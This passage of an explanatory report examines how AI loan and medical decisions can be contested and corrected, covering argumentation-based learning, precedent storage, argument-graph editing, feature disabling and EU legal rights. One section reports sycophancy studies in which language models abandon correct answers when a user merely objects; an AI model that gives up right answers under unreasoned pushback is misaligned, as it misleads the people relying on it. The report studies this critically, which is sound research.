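Incremental redress was faster than relearning in every run. On the voting data, it took 10 to 185 milliseconds, while relearning took about 670. On the mushroom data, it took at most 12 seconds, while relearning took eight to ten minutes.

However, the number of rules changed in only 16 of the 60 runs. In the others, the new example probably already fitted the existing rules, so there was nothing to contest. It is fairer to compare speeds on those 16 runs alone, where incremental redress was still at least three times as fast on the voting data and about 40 times as fast on the mushroom data.

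The researchers measured only running times and numbers of rules, not accuracy on unseen cases before or after a redress. Dejl and colleagues describe this work as offering a form of global contestability, and its corrections do reach other cases. But the definition requires those cases to turn out better, and the experiments do not show that they do.

The method also assumes that the background rules are fixed and that new examples never contradict earlier ones. De Angelis and colleagues suggest relaxing both assumptions in future work. For instance, an applicant could support a challenge with a new fact, such as owning a house.

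### A decided case as a precedent

A bank could also carry Jo's success forward without writing a rule, by storing the decision as a precedent. In argumentation-based case reasoning, known as AA-CBR, each past case is an argument made up of a set of features and an outcome. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, describe how the graph works:

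- A default argument with no features represents the outcome when nothing is known.
- A past case attacks a less specific one with the opposite outcome, where less specific means having only some of its features. If several cases with the same outcome could make the attack, only the closest ones do.
- The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks, which removes irrelevant precedents.
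- The system gives the default outcome if the default argument is in the grounded extension, and the opposite outcome otherwise.

Suppose the bank's default is to lend, and it once refused an applicant whose only recorded feature was career breaks. Jo's features are career breaks and parental leave. The old refusal attacks the default and nothing attacks the refusal, so the system refuses Jo. Suppose a manager then overrules the system's decision and the bank stores Jo's case as a loan. This revision is an expansion that adds Jo's case as an attacker of the old refusal, so the default is accepted again for every later applicant with both features.

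Precedents and learnt exceptions are closely related. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni prove in *Greedy ABA Learning for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) that one version of ABA Learning gives the same results as AA-CBR, provided that no two past cases with the same features have different outcomes. This version builds an exception from all the recorded features of a case, whereas the exception for Jo used only maternity. The program in the redress experiments also uses a greedy strategy, so its exceptions may be narrower than Jo's example suggests.

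Including every feature can make a precedent too narrow. Suppose Jo's file also records that Jo is under 25, which counts against an applicant. A 40-year-old with the same breaks and leave lacks this feature, so Jo's precedent is irrelevant and the bank refuses a stronger applicant. AA-CBR allows this because it ignores which side a feature favours. Paulino-Passos and Toni correct this by storing extra versions of each case with some or all of the losing side's features removed. The 40-year-old would then get the loan, but the number of stored cases doubles with each such feature.

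Precedents are easier to avoid when case files are more detailed. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers legal cases with 26 possible factors, which allow 2²⁶, or about 67 million, different descriptions. A lawyer can nearly always find a factor that distinguishes a new case from an inconvenient precedent. The paper recommends applying precedents to separate issues within a case. Jo's case would then settle whether parental leave excuses a career break, and the bank would use other precedents to decide whether an applicant can afford the repayments.

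Old files may also lack the feature that matters, because nobody at the bank recorded why earlier applicants had taken breaks. In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) address this by having a language model reread the text of each past case in light of the new applicant's features. On synthetic credit card applications with ten possible factors, this method predicted the AA-CBR outcome better than a single prompt containing all the cases, but only when the new application had many factors.

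### How a correct decision can spoil another

Storing a decision can do harm even if the decision is right. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove this with an example about homicide and defamation, which translates into lending as follows. The default is again to lend, and the bank has four past cases:

- career breaks: refusal;
- career breaks and parental leave: loan;
- a missed payment: refusal;
- a missed payment that was the bank's own error: loan.

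Ana has career breaks, parental leave and a missed payment. The system refuses her a loan because nothing excuses the missed payment. Max has the same features, but his missed payment was the bank's error. His parental leave answers the objection about career breaks, and the bank's error answers the one about the missed payment, so the system would grant him a loan.

Now suppose the bank decides Ana's case first and stores the refusal. Her case attacks the parental-leave precedent because it has all of that precedent's features, one additional feature, and the opposite outcome. The old refusal for career breaks then has no undefeated attacker, so it defeats the default, and the system now refuses Max. The system had predicted Ana's refusal, and the reason for it does not apply to Max, but storing it means that parental leave no longer excuses his career break.

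Paulino-Passos and Toni found the same effect in a collection of 32 US trade-secret cases. They describe two hypothetical new cases where a lawyer could win one just by having the court decide the other first.

They fix this by storing a case only if it is surprising, meaning the system would have predicted a different outcome without it. Ana's refusal is not surprising, so the bank would leave it out, and Max would get the loan. They prove that with this filter, adding a decision the system already predicted never changes another prediction.

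The filter keeps surprising decisions whether or not they are right. If a careless manager approves a bad loan, the case is surprising, so the bank stores it. If two applicants with identical features receive different decisions, the system keeps the surprising one. Jo's success would therefore replace an earlier refusal of an identical applicant, whichever decision was better.

### Corrections that conflict with each other

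Two sound corrections may give opposite answers for a later applicant to whom both apply. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2025), in *Agentified Argumentative Learning*, illustrate this with the Nixon diamond. Their system learns from a few examples that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are militarists. Its background knowledge includes the rules that pacifists vote against war, militarists vote for it, and nobody does both. When Nixon, who is both a Quaker and a Republican, is added, the framework has no stable extension, so the system cannot reach a conclusion. If the system allows exceptions to the rules, it can learn two frameworks, one for each answer.

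The researchers propose that the system should then look for a fact that would settle the matter, such as how Nixon voted in the past. A bank's system could similarly ask an applicant for another document. The researchers illustrate the proposal with one example and have not yet defined the algorithm. The approach works only if some obtainable fact distinguishes between the two answers.

Legal theorists have studied a related problem with precedents. If a court decides for one side, it should also decide for that side in any later case where that side's position is at least as strong. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes what happens when past cases break this constraint. Suppose the bank lends to an applicant with large debts and a steady job, then refuses one who has the same debts and job plus a good payment record. If a third applicant matches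 the second, the first decision supports granting the loan, but the later refusal supports denying it.

One safeguard is to check each decision before storing it. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) gives a rule that lets a court add a case only if the collection stays consistent. This rule would have flagged the refusal of the stronger applicant, but it would not have shown which of the two decisions was wrong. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) uses the hierarchy of courts and the dates of decisions to choose between precedents that are already inconsistent.

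### Testing a correction before saving it

The bank could generalise from Jo's successful challenge in several ways. The table shows how three employed people would fare under four possible exceptions: Jo; a father who took parental leave; and Bob, whose leave had no such excuse.

| Exception applies to | Jo | The father | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo only | loan | refusal | refusal |
| Maternity leave | loan | refusal | refusal |
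| Parental leave | loan | loan | refusal |
| Any leave | loan | loan | loan |

If the exception was made because caring for a child is a poor predictor of whether someone will repay, then the third version is right, the first two are too narrow, and the fourth is too wide.

An obvious way to check a revision is to rerun past cases and list every verdict that changes. This would expose the fourth version, because Bob would now get the loan he was refused. The check is much worse at detecting an exception that is too narrow. If the bank refused the father last year, the maternity exception appears safe because it leaves his verdict unchanged, while the better exception changes his verdict and so appears to break an earlier decision.

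A person should therefore review each changed verdict, since some changes correct old mistakes. Incremental redress does not allow such corrections, because it preserves every earlier example. Suppose one of those examples is the refusal of an applicant with the same recorded facts as Jo. No rule can distinguish the two applicants without naming one of them, so the system would have to name one in an exception or learn rules that make both verdicts defensible for anyone with those facts. An old mistake could therefore stop Jo's success from helping anyone else.

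The bank could check whether an exception is too narrow or too wide by changing one fact at a time in Jo's file. If changing "mother" to "father" turns the approval into a refusal, the exception may be too narrow, and someone should ask whether that difference matters. If Jo still gets the loan after the bank deletes the parental leave, the exception depends on something other than Jo's reason and may be too wide. These tests need no past decisions, but someone has to think of the right facts to change.

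The bank should also test the exception on cases that were not used to write it, with verdicts from people who have not seen the system's answers. It should measure accuracy separately among the applicants whose verdicts could change, because the exception may barely affect overall accuracy. If one applicant in 500 has taken parental leave, treating all of them wrongly lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. These applicants are easy to identify because the exception specifies whom it applies to.

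Evaluations should also count gains and losses separately. ArgEval's net gain of about 251 labels could mean that 251 became right and none became wrong, or that 400 became right and 149 wrong. Dejl and colleagues report only the overall rates. A doctor deciding whether to save the edits would want to see the patients whose recommendations were right before the edits.

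## Whether the argument graph controls what the agent does

A correction to a graph can help later applicants only if the graph influences later decisions. Suppose three banks show Jo the same graph, in which *b* (the career breaks) attacks *a* (the argument for the loan). All three agree to add *c* (parental leave), which attacks *b*. The effect of this correction depends on how each bank uses its graph.

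| Role of the graph | Effect on Jo's refusal | What must happen before later decisions change |
|---|---|---|
| It computes the decision | The verdict changes at once | The bank keeps the correction in a graph or rule that it reuses |
| It approximates a trained model, which decides | None | The bank retrains the model or disables part of it |
| It justifies a decision made some other way | None, unless a person acts on it | Someone changes the decision system or blocks its mistakes from outside |

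### When the graph computes the decision

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a language model propose the arguments and that a separate program, the solver, apply the semantics to determine which to accept. In the paper's medical example, the system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. When a physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, the solver recomputes the whole graph, and the recommendation may flip.

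*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web interface of this kind for argumentative language models. The user enters a yes-or-no claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and sees a tree of arguments. Each argument has a slider for its base score and buttons for adding attackers and supporters. The user can also upload documents or type a remark in a chat window, and the system can turn the remark into a new argument.

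The language model still extracts the facts, writes the arguments and sets the base scores before the solver starts. If it reads the letter from Jo's employer and records only that Jo was absent for fourteen months, *c* never enters the graph. Jo can add *c* by hand, but only after noticing that it is missing. Vasileiou and colleagues would attach to each argument a pointer to its source passage, which helps a reader catch an invented claim but not an omitted one. Lowering a score corrects only the current case, since the model may score the next applicant's career breaks just as high.

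Edits are also easy to lose. An argumentative language model writes a new graph for every claim, so *c* disappears if the bank reruns Jo's case after receiving a new payslip. Vasileiou and colleagues imagine an agent that regenerates the graph to respect what the user has told it. That is better than starting afresh, but the agent might reword *c*, attach it to a different argument or give it a lower score. They say future evaluations should test whether corrections propagate properly. A simple precaution is to store each user's edits separately, reapply them whenever the model writes a new graph, and warn the user if an edited argument no longer has anything to attack. The shared graphs of ArgEval and the learnt rules of ABA redress avoid the problem because the system reuses them.

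### Using the semantics to train the model

Training could in principle carry a correction into the language model itself. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) use the same semantics, DF-QuAD, to train the model and to compute verdicts on claims in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*. One component of their system writes arguments for and against a claim, and another gives each argument a base score. The claim itself starts at 0.5. The system labels the claim "true" if its final strength is two thirds or above, "false" if it is one third or below, and "uncertain" in between.

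To train the scoring component, the researchers use claims with known labels and set a target strength of 1 for true, 0 for false and 0.5 for uncertain. The error is the squared distance from the target. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, the training program can calculate how each base score affects the error and adjust the model. Suppose a true claim has one supporter and one attacker, both scored 0.6. Its strength is 0.5 and the error is 0.25. The derivative of the error is −0.5 for the supporter's score and 0.5 for the attacker's, so training raises the supporter's score and lowers the attacker's by equal amounts. Both scores change even if only one was wrong, because the label doesn't show which.

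The researchers also trained the component that writes arguments, rewarding it when its arguments led to the right verdict. They tested the system on 750 claims, 250 for each label, and on 1,746 real claims from a fact-checking collection. All the methods in the table use the same small language model, Qwen3-8B. The second column of results gives balanced accuracy, which weights the three labels equally, so guessing would score about 0.33 on either set.

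| Method | Balanced set | Fact-checking set |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no further training | 0.635 | 0.454 |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled examples | 0.659 | 0.446 |
| Direct answer, trained by reinforcement learning | 0.592 | 0.485 |
| Arguments, no training | 0.585 | 0.406 |
| Arguments, trained writer only | 0.591 | 0.426 |
| Arguments, trained scorer only | 0.677 | 0.460 |

Training the scorer brought the argumentative method level with direct answers, while training the writer helped only slightly. Training both gave no further gain.

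For someone who wants to contest a score, it matters more whether the scorer ranks arguments in their intended order of quality. The untrained model's rank correlation with that order was 0.878. The trained scorer in the last row gave better verdicts, but its scores were less meaningful, with a correlation of only 0.709. Adding training objectives for ranking and consistency raised the correlation to 0.921 but lowered accuracy on the balanced set to 0.584.

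The wording of an argument also affects its score. When the untrained model scored paraphrases of the same argument, the variance was 0.013, a standard deviation of about 0.11, so Jo might gain or lose a tenth of a point by rephrasing *c*. The two added objectives reduced the variance to 0.006.

The system does not yet learn from users. It generates a new graph for each claim, and its training labels came from existing datasets. A bank could add Jo's case to the training data, labeled "loan", but the label would not record that parental leave was the reason. The graphs also have only one layer, so *c* could support the loan but not attack *b*.

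### When the graph approximates a trained model

Many banks already have a trained model that works well and would rather explain it than replace it. Leofante and colleagues point to several methods for abstracting such models into argument graphs, including SpArX for neural networks. Roughly, SpArX turns neurons into arguments, and positive and negative connections into supports and attacks. A large network would give an unreadable graph, so SpArX has to simplify, and the simplified graph may differ from the network.

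A graph can predict a model's decisions without showing how the model makes them. Suppose the bank's network penalises gaps in pension contributions, which nearly always accompany career breaks. A graph that cites career breaks might predict 98 of 100 decisions correctly. If Jo won the argument about career breaks and the bank made the network ignore them, it would still refuse the same people because of their pension gaps. Leofante and colleagues also warn that some explanation methods give very different explanations to people with similar data. One applicant might then see a reason to object while another with the same grounds for complaint does not.

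Even if the graph is faithful, editing it does not change the network. Someone has to pass the correction back to the network. Two older systems show how this can work, although neither uses an argument graph.

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people correct text classifiers by disabling learned features. Each classifier had 30 features, and the system displayed each one as a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most. Ten crowd workers judged which class, if any, the phrases indicated. If the majority disagreed with how the classifier used a feature, the system set that feature's outgoing weights to zero. It then retrained the final layer on the original data, keeping those weights at zero.

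One classifier that distinguished surgeons from nurses by their biographies had learned to rely on gender. The workers' answers disabled about 11 of its 30 features on average, which reduced one measure of gender bias from 0.250 to 0.163 and another from 0.338 to 0.149. The workers had kept features that responded to gender and occupation together, as in "she supervises nursing students". When a single annotator disabled every feature with prominent gendered phrases, bias fell further, while the macro F1 score, a measure of accuracy that weights the classes equally, dropped only from 0.950 to 0.933.

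The same procedure increased gender bias in a classifier for abusive language. The workers had left on many features that responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. Disabling the 18 of 30 features that involved gendered words reduced three of the four bias measures but lowered accuracy somewhat. A network's features don't necessarily correspond to separate reasons, so it may be impossible to remove a bad reason without also removing a good one. The method also needs more human effort as models grow. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that even BERT-base, a small language model by current standards, has 768 features before its final layer.

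Corrections in FIND did carry over to new material. A classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts had learned the names of frequent posters. Disabling about 14 features lowered its F1 score on similar posts from 0.853 to 0.828 but raised it on unrelated web pages from 0.731 to 0.799.

Three years later, Russo and Toni, in *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks*, replaced the word clouds with a causal graph. Their network learns to predict each variable from all the others. The procedure for contesting it is a loop:

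1. The program measures the influence of each variable on each other variable from the network's first-layer weights.
2. It draws an arrow from one variable to another if that influence is above a threshold and stronger than the influence in the opposite direction.
3. An expert deletes arrows that make no sense.
4. The program sets the corresponding weights to zero, retrains the network and draws the graph again. The loop ends when the expert has no more objections.

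The retrained network cannot use a deleted relationship directly, although indirect effects may remain in its hidden layers.

In one test, the network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The unconstrained version used 210 relationships, and an automatically chosen threshold reduced these to 46. Some of the remaining relationships had income influencing sex and age, which is absurd, and deleting relationships of this kind left 30. With 20,000 training examples, the network's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner) was 0.76 with no constraints, 0.86 with 46 relationships and 0.86 with 30. The automatic pruning therefore produced the whole gain, and the common-sense corrections did not lower the AUC. On Californian house prices, however, pruning raised the mean squared error from 0.66 to 1.02 with the largest training set. Russo and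 Toni made the corrections themselves, so these results do not show how well outside experts would use the method.

The later *Argumentative Causal Discovery* (Russo, Rapberger and Toni, 2024) uses assumption-based argumentation to learn the causal graph from data, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) adds language models to an argumentation-driven method. Leofante and colleagues describe work by Dreyer and others that retrains an image classifier to rely less on a chosen visual concept.

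Disabling a component is a blunt way to help Jo. If the bank cut every connection from career breaks to the loan decision, it would also stop counting Bob's unexcused leave against him. An exception for parental leave requires the network to distinguish two kinds of break, so the bank would probably have to retrain it on examples of both.

### When the graph is written after the decision

A bank could also leave its decision model unchanged and ask a language model to write an argument graph defending each refusal. Jo could then refute *b* without affecting the decision, and the language model could supply another reason. Such a graph is of little use unless someone has a duty to act when the defence fails.

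*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) builds its proposal around that duty. It treats the decision system as a black box, visible only through its inputs and outputs, and checks it against external norms, such as laws and the organisation's policies. It distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision was made, from a justification, which shows that the decision was acceptable. "We took your age into account" may explain a refused loan, but it does not justify the refusal under anti-discrimination law. The bank might justify it by citing a policy that loans must end before the borrower retires.

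An appeal is a dialogue between the person affected and a representative of the system. As in Prakken's protocols, each side can demand reasons and attack the other's arguments, and the side that runs out of adequate replies loses. Arguments that rest on perceived facts, such as the date on an identity card, are generally the strongest. In Jo's case, the representative might cite the career breaks, and Jo might reply with the employer's letter and a clause in the bank's policy that excuses parental leave.

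If the bank upholds the appeal, its representatives become obliged, for instance, to reverse the refusal or amend the system. The black box itself is unchanged and would refuse the next parent too. Dignum and colleagues suggest that their framework could also check each decision before release, so a recorded norm about parental leave could stop the next such refusal. They expect individual appeals to produce local changes and audits to produce global ones.

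This approach works with any system whose behaviour someone can observe, including one that the bank bought and cannot inspect. But a justification that the policy permits may not be the real reason for a decision. The network might refuse Jo because of the breaks while the representative defends the refusal by citing Jo's income. If the policy allows refusals based on income, Jo loses the dispute and the network keeps penalising breaks. An audit could uncover this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the breaks. Dignum and colleagues cite a prototype arbitrator for such dialogues, but their paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no trial.

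### Why giving in is not redress

A language model that changes its answer whenever a user objects may look contestable. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested how small open models respond to an objection that gives no reason. The models answered multiple-choice questions and then received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on the same 1,000 questions under two reply-length limits.

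| Limit on reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens (word fragments) | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

With room to reason, the model corrected about 147 wrong answers and changed about 90 right ones to wrong ones. If a model abandons a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, pushback raises accuracy only when the initial accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is 76% here. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports worse results for two other small models, which abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones.

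Larger models differ greatly from one another. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 tests on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, comparing each conversation with an identical one that lacked the user's objection. They also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. When a user disagreed fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones by 51 percentage points, largely because it redid the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones by 16.5 points, and 98% of its replies that showed no new working switched to the other answer.

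Some of these changes are improvements, but none of them is redress, because the user has given no grounds. Jo would win by objecting, while an applicant with an equally good case who accepted the refusal would get nothing. The bank would have no finding to apply to later cases, and a manager could reverse Jo's success by asking the model again whether it was sure. If a second look makes decisions more accurate, the bank should take a second look at every case before anyone complains.

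Telling the model not to change an answer without a reason may not be enough. In Lee's short-reply test, that instruction had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B. Written reasons can help, but they can also entrench mistakes. In some of Huang and Zhang's tests, Sonnet 4.6 was less likely to abandon a correct answer when the conversation included a full derivation, and less likely to abandon a wrong one when the derivation contained a planted error.

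### What a separate solver prevents

When a separate solver computes the verdict from the graph, asking only "Are you sure?" does not change the verdict, because the question adds no argument to the graph.

The protection weakens if a language model turns users' remarks into arguments. In the earlier DF-QuAD example, *b* left *a* at 0.10. Suppose Jo types "I really do deserve this loan", and the model adds it as a supporter of *a* with a score of 0.6. That raises *a* to 0.40, as much as the ten-year payment record did. If Jo rephrases the point and the model adds it again with the same score, *a* reaches 0.52, enough for approval at a cut-off of 0.5. The solver has calculated the scores correctly, but Jo has gained approval by repeating a claim. A slider makes it even easier to change the result, because Jo can set *b* to zero without typing anything.

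Lee and Huang and Zhang tested models that answered questions directly, so their results do not show how often a model would inflate an argument's score under pressure. A designer can limit the opportunity for inflation by withholding the rest of the conversation and the user's preferred verdict from the model that scores a new argument. The system can also merge arguments that repeat each other and freeze existing scores unless someone gives a reason to change them. It can require every new factual claim to cite a document, such as Jo's letter, so that Jo's insistence alone is not enough.

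## Who may challenge and who may revise

A dispute between Jo and a bank involves four powers. The first is starting a challenge, which obliges the bank to respond. The others are supplying grounds for the challenge, deciding whether those grounds succeed, and changing the framework that later cases share. If the bank demands a document for every factual claim, it limits the second power by deciding what Jo may use as grounds.

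Software can give one person several of these powers without anyone having planned it. A user who drags *b*'s slider to zero starts a challenge and decides it at once, without giving any grounds. A doctor who edits one of ArgEval's general graphs can exercise all four powers. The table shows one way Jo's bank could separate them.

| | Start a challenge | Supply grounds | Decide whether they succeed | Alter the shared framework |
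|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | against Jo's own refusal | yes | no | no |
| Jo's representative | for Jo, or for a group | yes | no | no |
| Bank officer | on noticing a mistake | yes | in single cases | may propose a change |
| Regulator | without any complaint | from audits | whether the policy is lawful | may order a change |
| Developer | on finding a fault | from tests | no | carries out approved changes |

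If the officer believes Jo's letter about parental leave, Jo gets the loan at once, but an exception for other parents has to wait for approval. Letting officers change the rules too would help the next parent sooner, but one careless officer could then loosen the policy for every customer. If the developer decided challenges, the person who wrote the rule about career breaks would be judging complaints about it. If Jo could change the rules, Jo could write an exception for anyone who had ever been away from work.

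A representative, unlike Jo, can compare fifty refusals and show that most of the applicants were parents. A regulator can find the same pattern without waiting for a complaint, but is badly placed to judge whether Jo's letter is genuine.

In Dignum and colleagues' scheme, representatives act for the algorithm rather than for the people it affects. They answer for its decisions and are responsible for modifying it. The people affected, called beneficiaries, may appeal, and authorised third parties may audit. The representatives therefore both defend the algorithm and have the power to change it, although a successful appeal or audit can oblige them to do so.

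### What the law gives

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22(3), quoted in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, gives the person affected the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and "to contest the decision". Jo therefore gets the first two powers, and the bank must provide a human who can intervene. Dignum and colleagues point out that the GDPR sets no exact procedure for contesting a decision. The GDPR also leaves open whether the automated system or the organisation using it should supply the justification.

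In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The ruling makes it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign every refusal.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a right to an explanation, even if a human takes the final decision. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the decision must rest on the output of a listed kind of high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The trade federation Leaseurope notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness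 count as high-risk, so Jo's case involves the right kind of system.

It is less clear whether Jo can use Article 86 yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed parts of it shortly before that date. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify systems like the bank's as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows that the article is in a different chapter, on market surveillance and remedies, which is not among the postponed parts. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, adds that obligations the Omnibus does not specifically address keep their existing dates.

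Jo could therefore argue that the right to an explanation already exists. The bank could reply that the right depends on a category of system that has no legal force until December 2027.

Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, may matter more in the long run. It deals with high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin to apply. The Act covers the operators of these systems only if the design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private bank that leaves an old system alone might stay outside the Act indefinitely. On that reading, a bank that redesigned its system in response to complaints would take on duties it could have avoided by ignoring them.

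Neither right requires the system to change. The bank would satisfy Article 86 by explaining that career breaks counted against Jo, and it could satisfy Article 22(3) by having an officer reconsider the case properly and refuse again. Even if the officer reverses the refusal, the rule about career breaks can stay. A separate GDPR right lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected, but that changes Jo's file, not the rule. The OECD principle that Leofante and colleagues quote is similarly about giving people the information they need to challenge an outcome.

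An obligation to change the rule would have to come from elsewhere, such as anti-discrimination law. Jo could make that argument to a court or a regulator. The AI Act also allows complaints to a market surveillance authority. *Section 4*, an online guide to the Act's remedies, lists this option alongside the right to an explanation.

### Enough to reopen a case, enough to overturn it

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes two standards for a challenger's evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it is enough to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. The paper bases its definition of contestability on the triggering standard, which requires a challenger to show a serious possibility of error. What counts as serious depends on the legal framework or social practice.

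One reason to set the first standard lower is that an unnecessary review costs much less than a bad loan. If a review costs the bank €50 and an uncorrected wrongful refusal costs the applicant €1,000, a review is worth its cost whenever it has more than a 5% chance of correcting a wrongful refusal. A 5% chance that the refusal was wrong would be too low to justify granting the loan.

The paper tests counterfactual explanations, which describe how the decision would have differed if some fact about the person had been different. Its examples show how much a challenger may have to add to such an explanation.

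| Person and decision | Counterfactual | What the person still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Behm, rejected for low-skill service jobs | A better personality test score would have led to an interview | The low score came from his bipolar disorder, which did not affect his work |
| Yaojun, a vegan, predicted to be at high risk of chronic fatigue | A non-vegan would not have had this prediction | He has thalassaemia, so his problem is too much iron, not too little |
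| Aisha, refused a mortgage | A debt-to-income ratio below a stated limit would have led to approval | Her ratio is already below that limit |

Aisha's case shows the difference between the two standards. The wrong record is enough to reopen her application, but the bank will not know whether to reverse the refusal until it corrects the figure and runs the application again. According to the paper, the bank could have found the error more easily by asking her to check her record at the start.

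In some cases the counterfactual is almost enough on its own. Suppose a model would have hired Kenji if he had one more year of experience, and would also have hired him if he were white. An employer would probably tell him about the experience, because explanation software usually looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. The paper argues that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, even though race was not the smallest change or the main reason.

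Kenji can rely on a counterfactual only if he finds out about it. The employer chooses which counterfactuals to disclose and has an interest in choosing harmless ones. The paper therefore proposes letting affected people put their own counterfactuals to the model repeatedly.

People challenging a decision may need to question the model many times. A model might reject a black woman who would also have been rejected as a white woman or a black man, but accepted as a white man. Testing race and sex separately would miss this. With *n* characteristics that should not matter, and one alternative for each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten. Unlimited questions would let people reconstruct the model or infer private information from it, so the number has to be capped, which in effect limits people's power to supply grounds for a challenge.

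An argument graph makes part of this easier, because Jo can see that *b* attacks *a*. The bank could automate the triggering standard by adding *c* provisionally and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, an officer reads the letter. But the bank would have to test all of Jo's grounds together. If the file contained two mistaken objections, correcting either one alone would leave the refusal in place, and a system that tested them separately would never open a review.

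Changing the shared rule requires different evidence from correcting one decision. A genuine letter is enough to overturn Jo's refusal, but it doesn't show whether other parents repay their loans. Repayment records might settle that question, but they won't help Jo if Jo's income is too low. A bank that uses one standard for both purposes will either demand statistics from people who only want their own case corrected or rewrite its policy because of one letter.

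### Limits built into the formal systems

Formal systems also allocate authority, usually in their definitions. De Angelis and colleagues, whose method learns exceptions from successful challenges, impose these limits:

- The learner keeps every background fact and rule.
- It can write new rules about an existing predicate, such as "employed", only if that predicate is on a list of learnable ones.
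- A challenger can contest only claims whose predicate is on the list.
- Nobody can contest a claim that is already among the training examples.

In De Angelis and colleagues' loan example, users can contest only the predicate "loan". Jo can contest the refusal because Jo's case was not one of the examples the system learned from, but Bob cannot contest his because his case was. Diana can contest her refusal but not the record that shows her without a job, so the method does not handle complaints that the facts are wrong. De Angelis and colleagues deal only with challenges to outputs and leave challenges to the reasoning or the whole model for later work.

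The choice of background rules also matters, because protecting one rule from revision can lead the system to learn a worse one. Jo won an exception to "breaks ← on leave" because the system had learned that rule and could therefore amend it. If the bank had supplied it as a background rule, Jo's challenge could still have succeeded, because "loan" is learnable, but the system would have had to work around the protected rule. It might have learned "loan ← maternity", which fits Claudia's loan, Bob's refusal and Jo's successful challenge, but would also give a loan to Diana, who has no job.

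Enforcement allows similar protection when a bank makes an attack a hard condition. In both methods, whoever sets up the problem chooses the limits, and the algorithm cannot check whether that choice was fair.

The same goes for the kinds of argument a system will accept. Dignum and colleagues list several that a person might use in an appeal:

- the decision offends a value, such as fairness;
- it departs from a norm that the organisation applied to others;
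- it rests on a factual error;
- the organisation chose the wrong norm or applied it wrongly;
- it put something in the wrong category, such as treating adult children as dependants;
- someone with the same characteristics got a different answer;
- there is another way to do what the organisation says can be done in only one way.

Jo's complaint could take several of these forms. If the bank accepted only complaints about factual errors, Jo could prove the dates of the leave but could not argue that counting it is unfair. Dignum and colleagues say that automatic arbitration would need a strict list of permitted arguments and evidence, and that the list itself could be contested and audited.

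A bank could make such challenges practical by recording when its limits decide a case. Whenever the solver finds no revision that would satisfy an applicant, the program could remove the protections one at a time and try again. If a solution appears once the attack from *b* to *a* loses its protection, the bank knows that this policy is blocking the applicant's revision. A regulator who saw that the same protected attack had blocked 300 applicants, most of them parents, would know which policy to examine. Someone other than whoever set the limits should hear the challenge, since otherwise the bank could protect a policy and then cite the protection as its reason for keeping it.

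Developers of large language models also divide authority, but in written guidance instead of graphs. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in October 2026, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of that, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets businesses that deploy Claude adjust its default behaviour, and users adjust it further within what those businesses allow. It also sets some firm rules that neither can change, and generally puts not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of being helpful. Jo could use an instruction to change how such a model behaves in one conversation, but the companies decide what the guidance says for everyone.

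### The case for each kind of reviser

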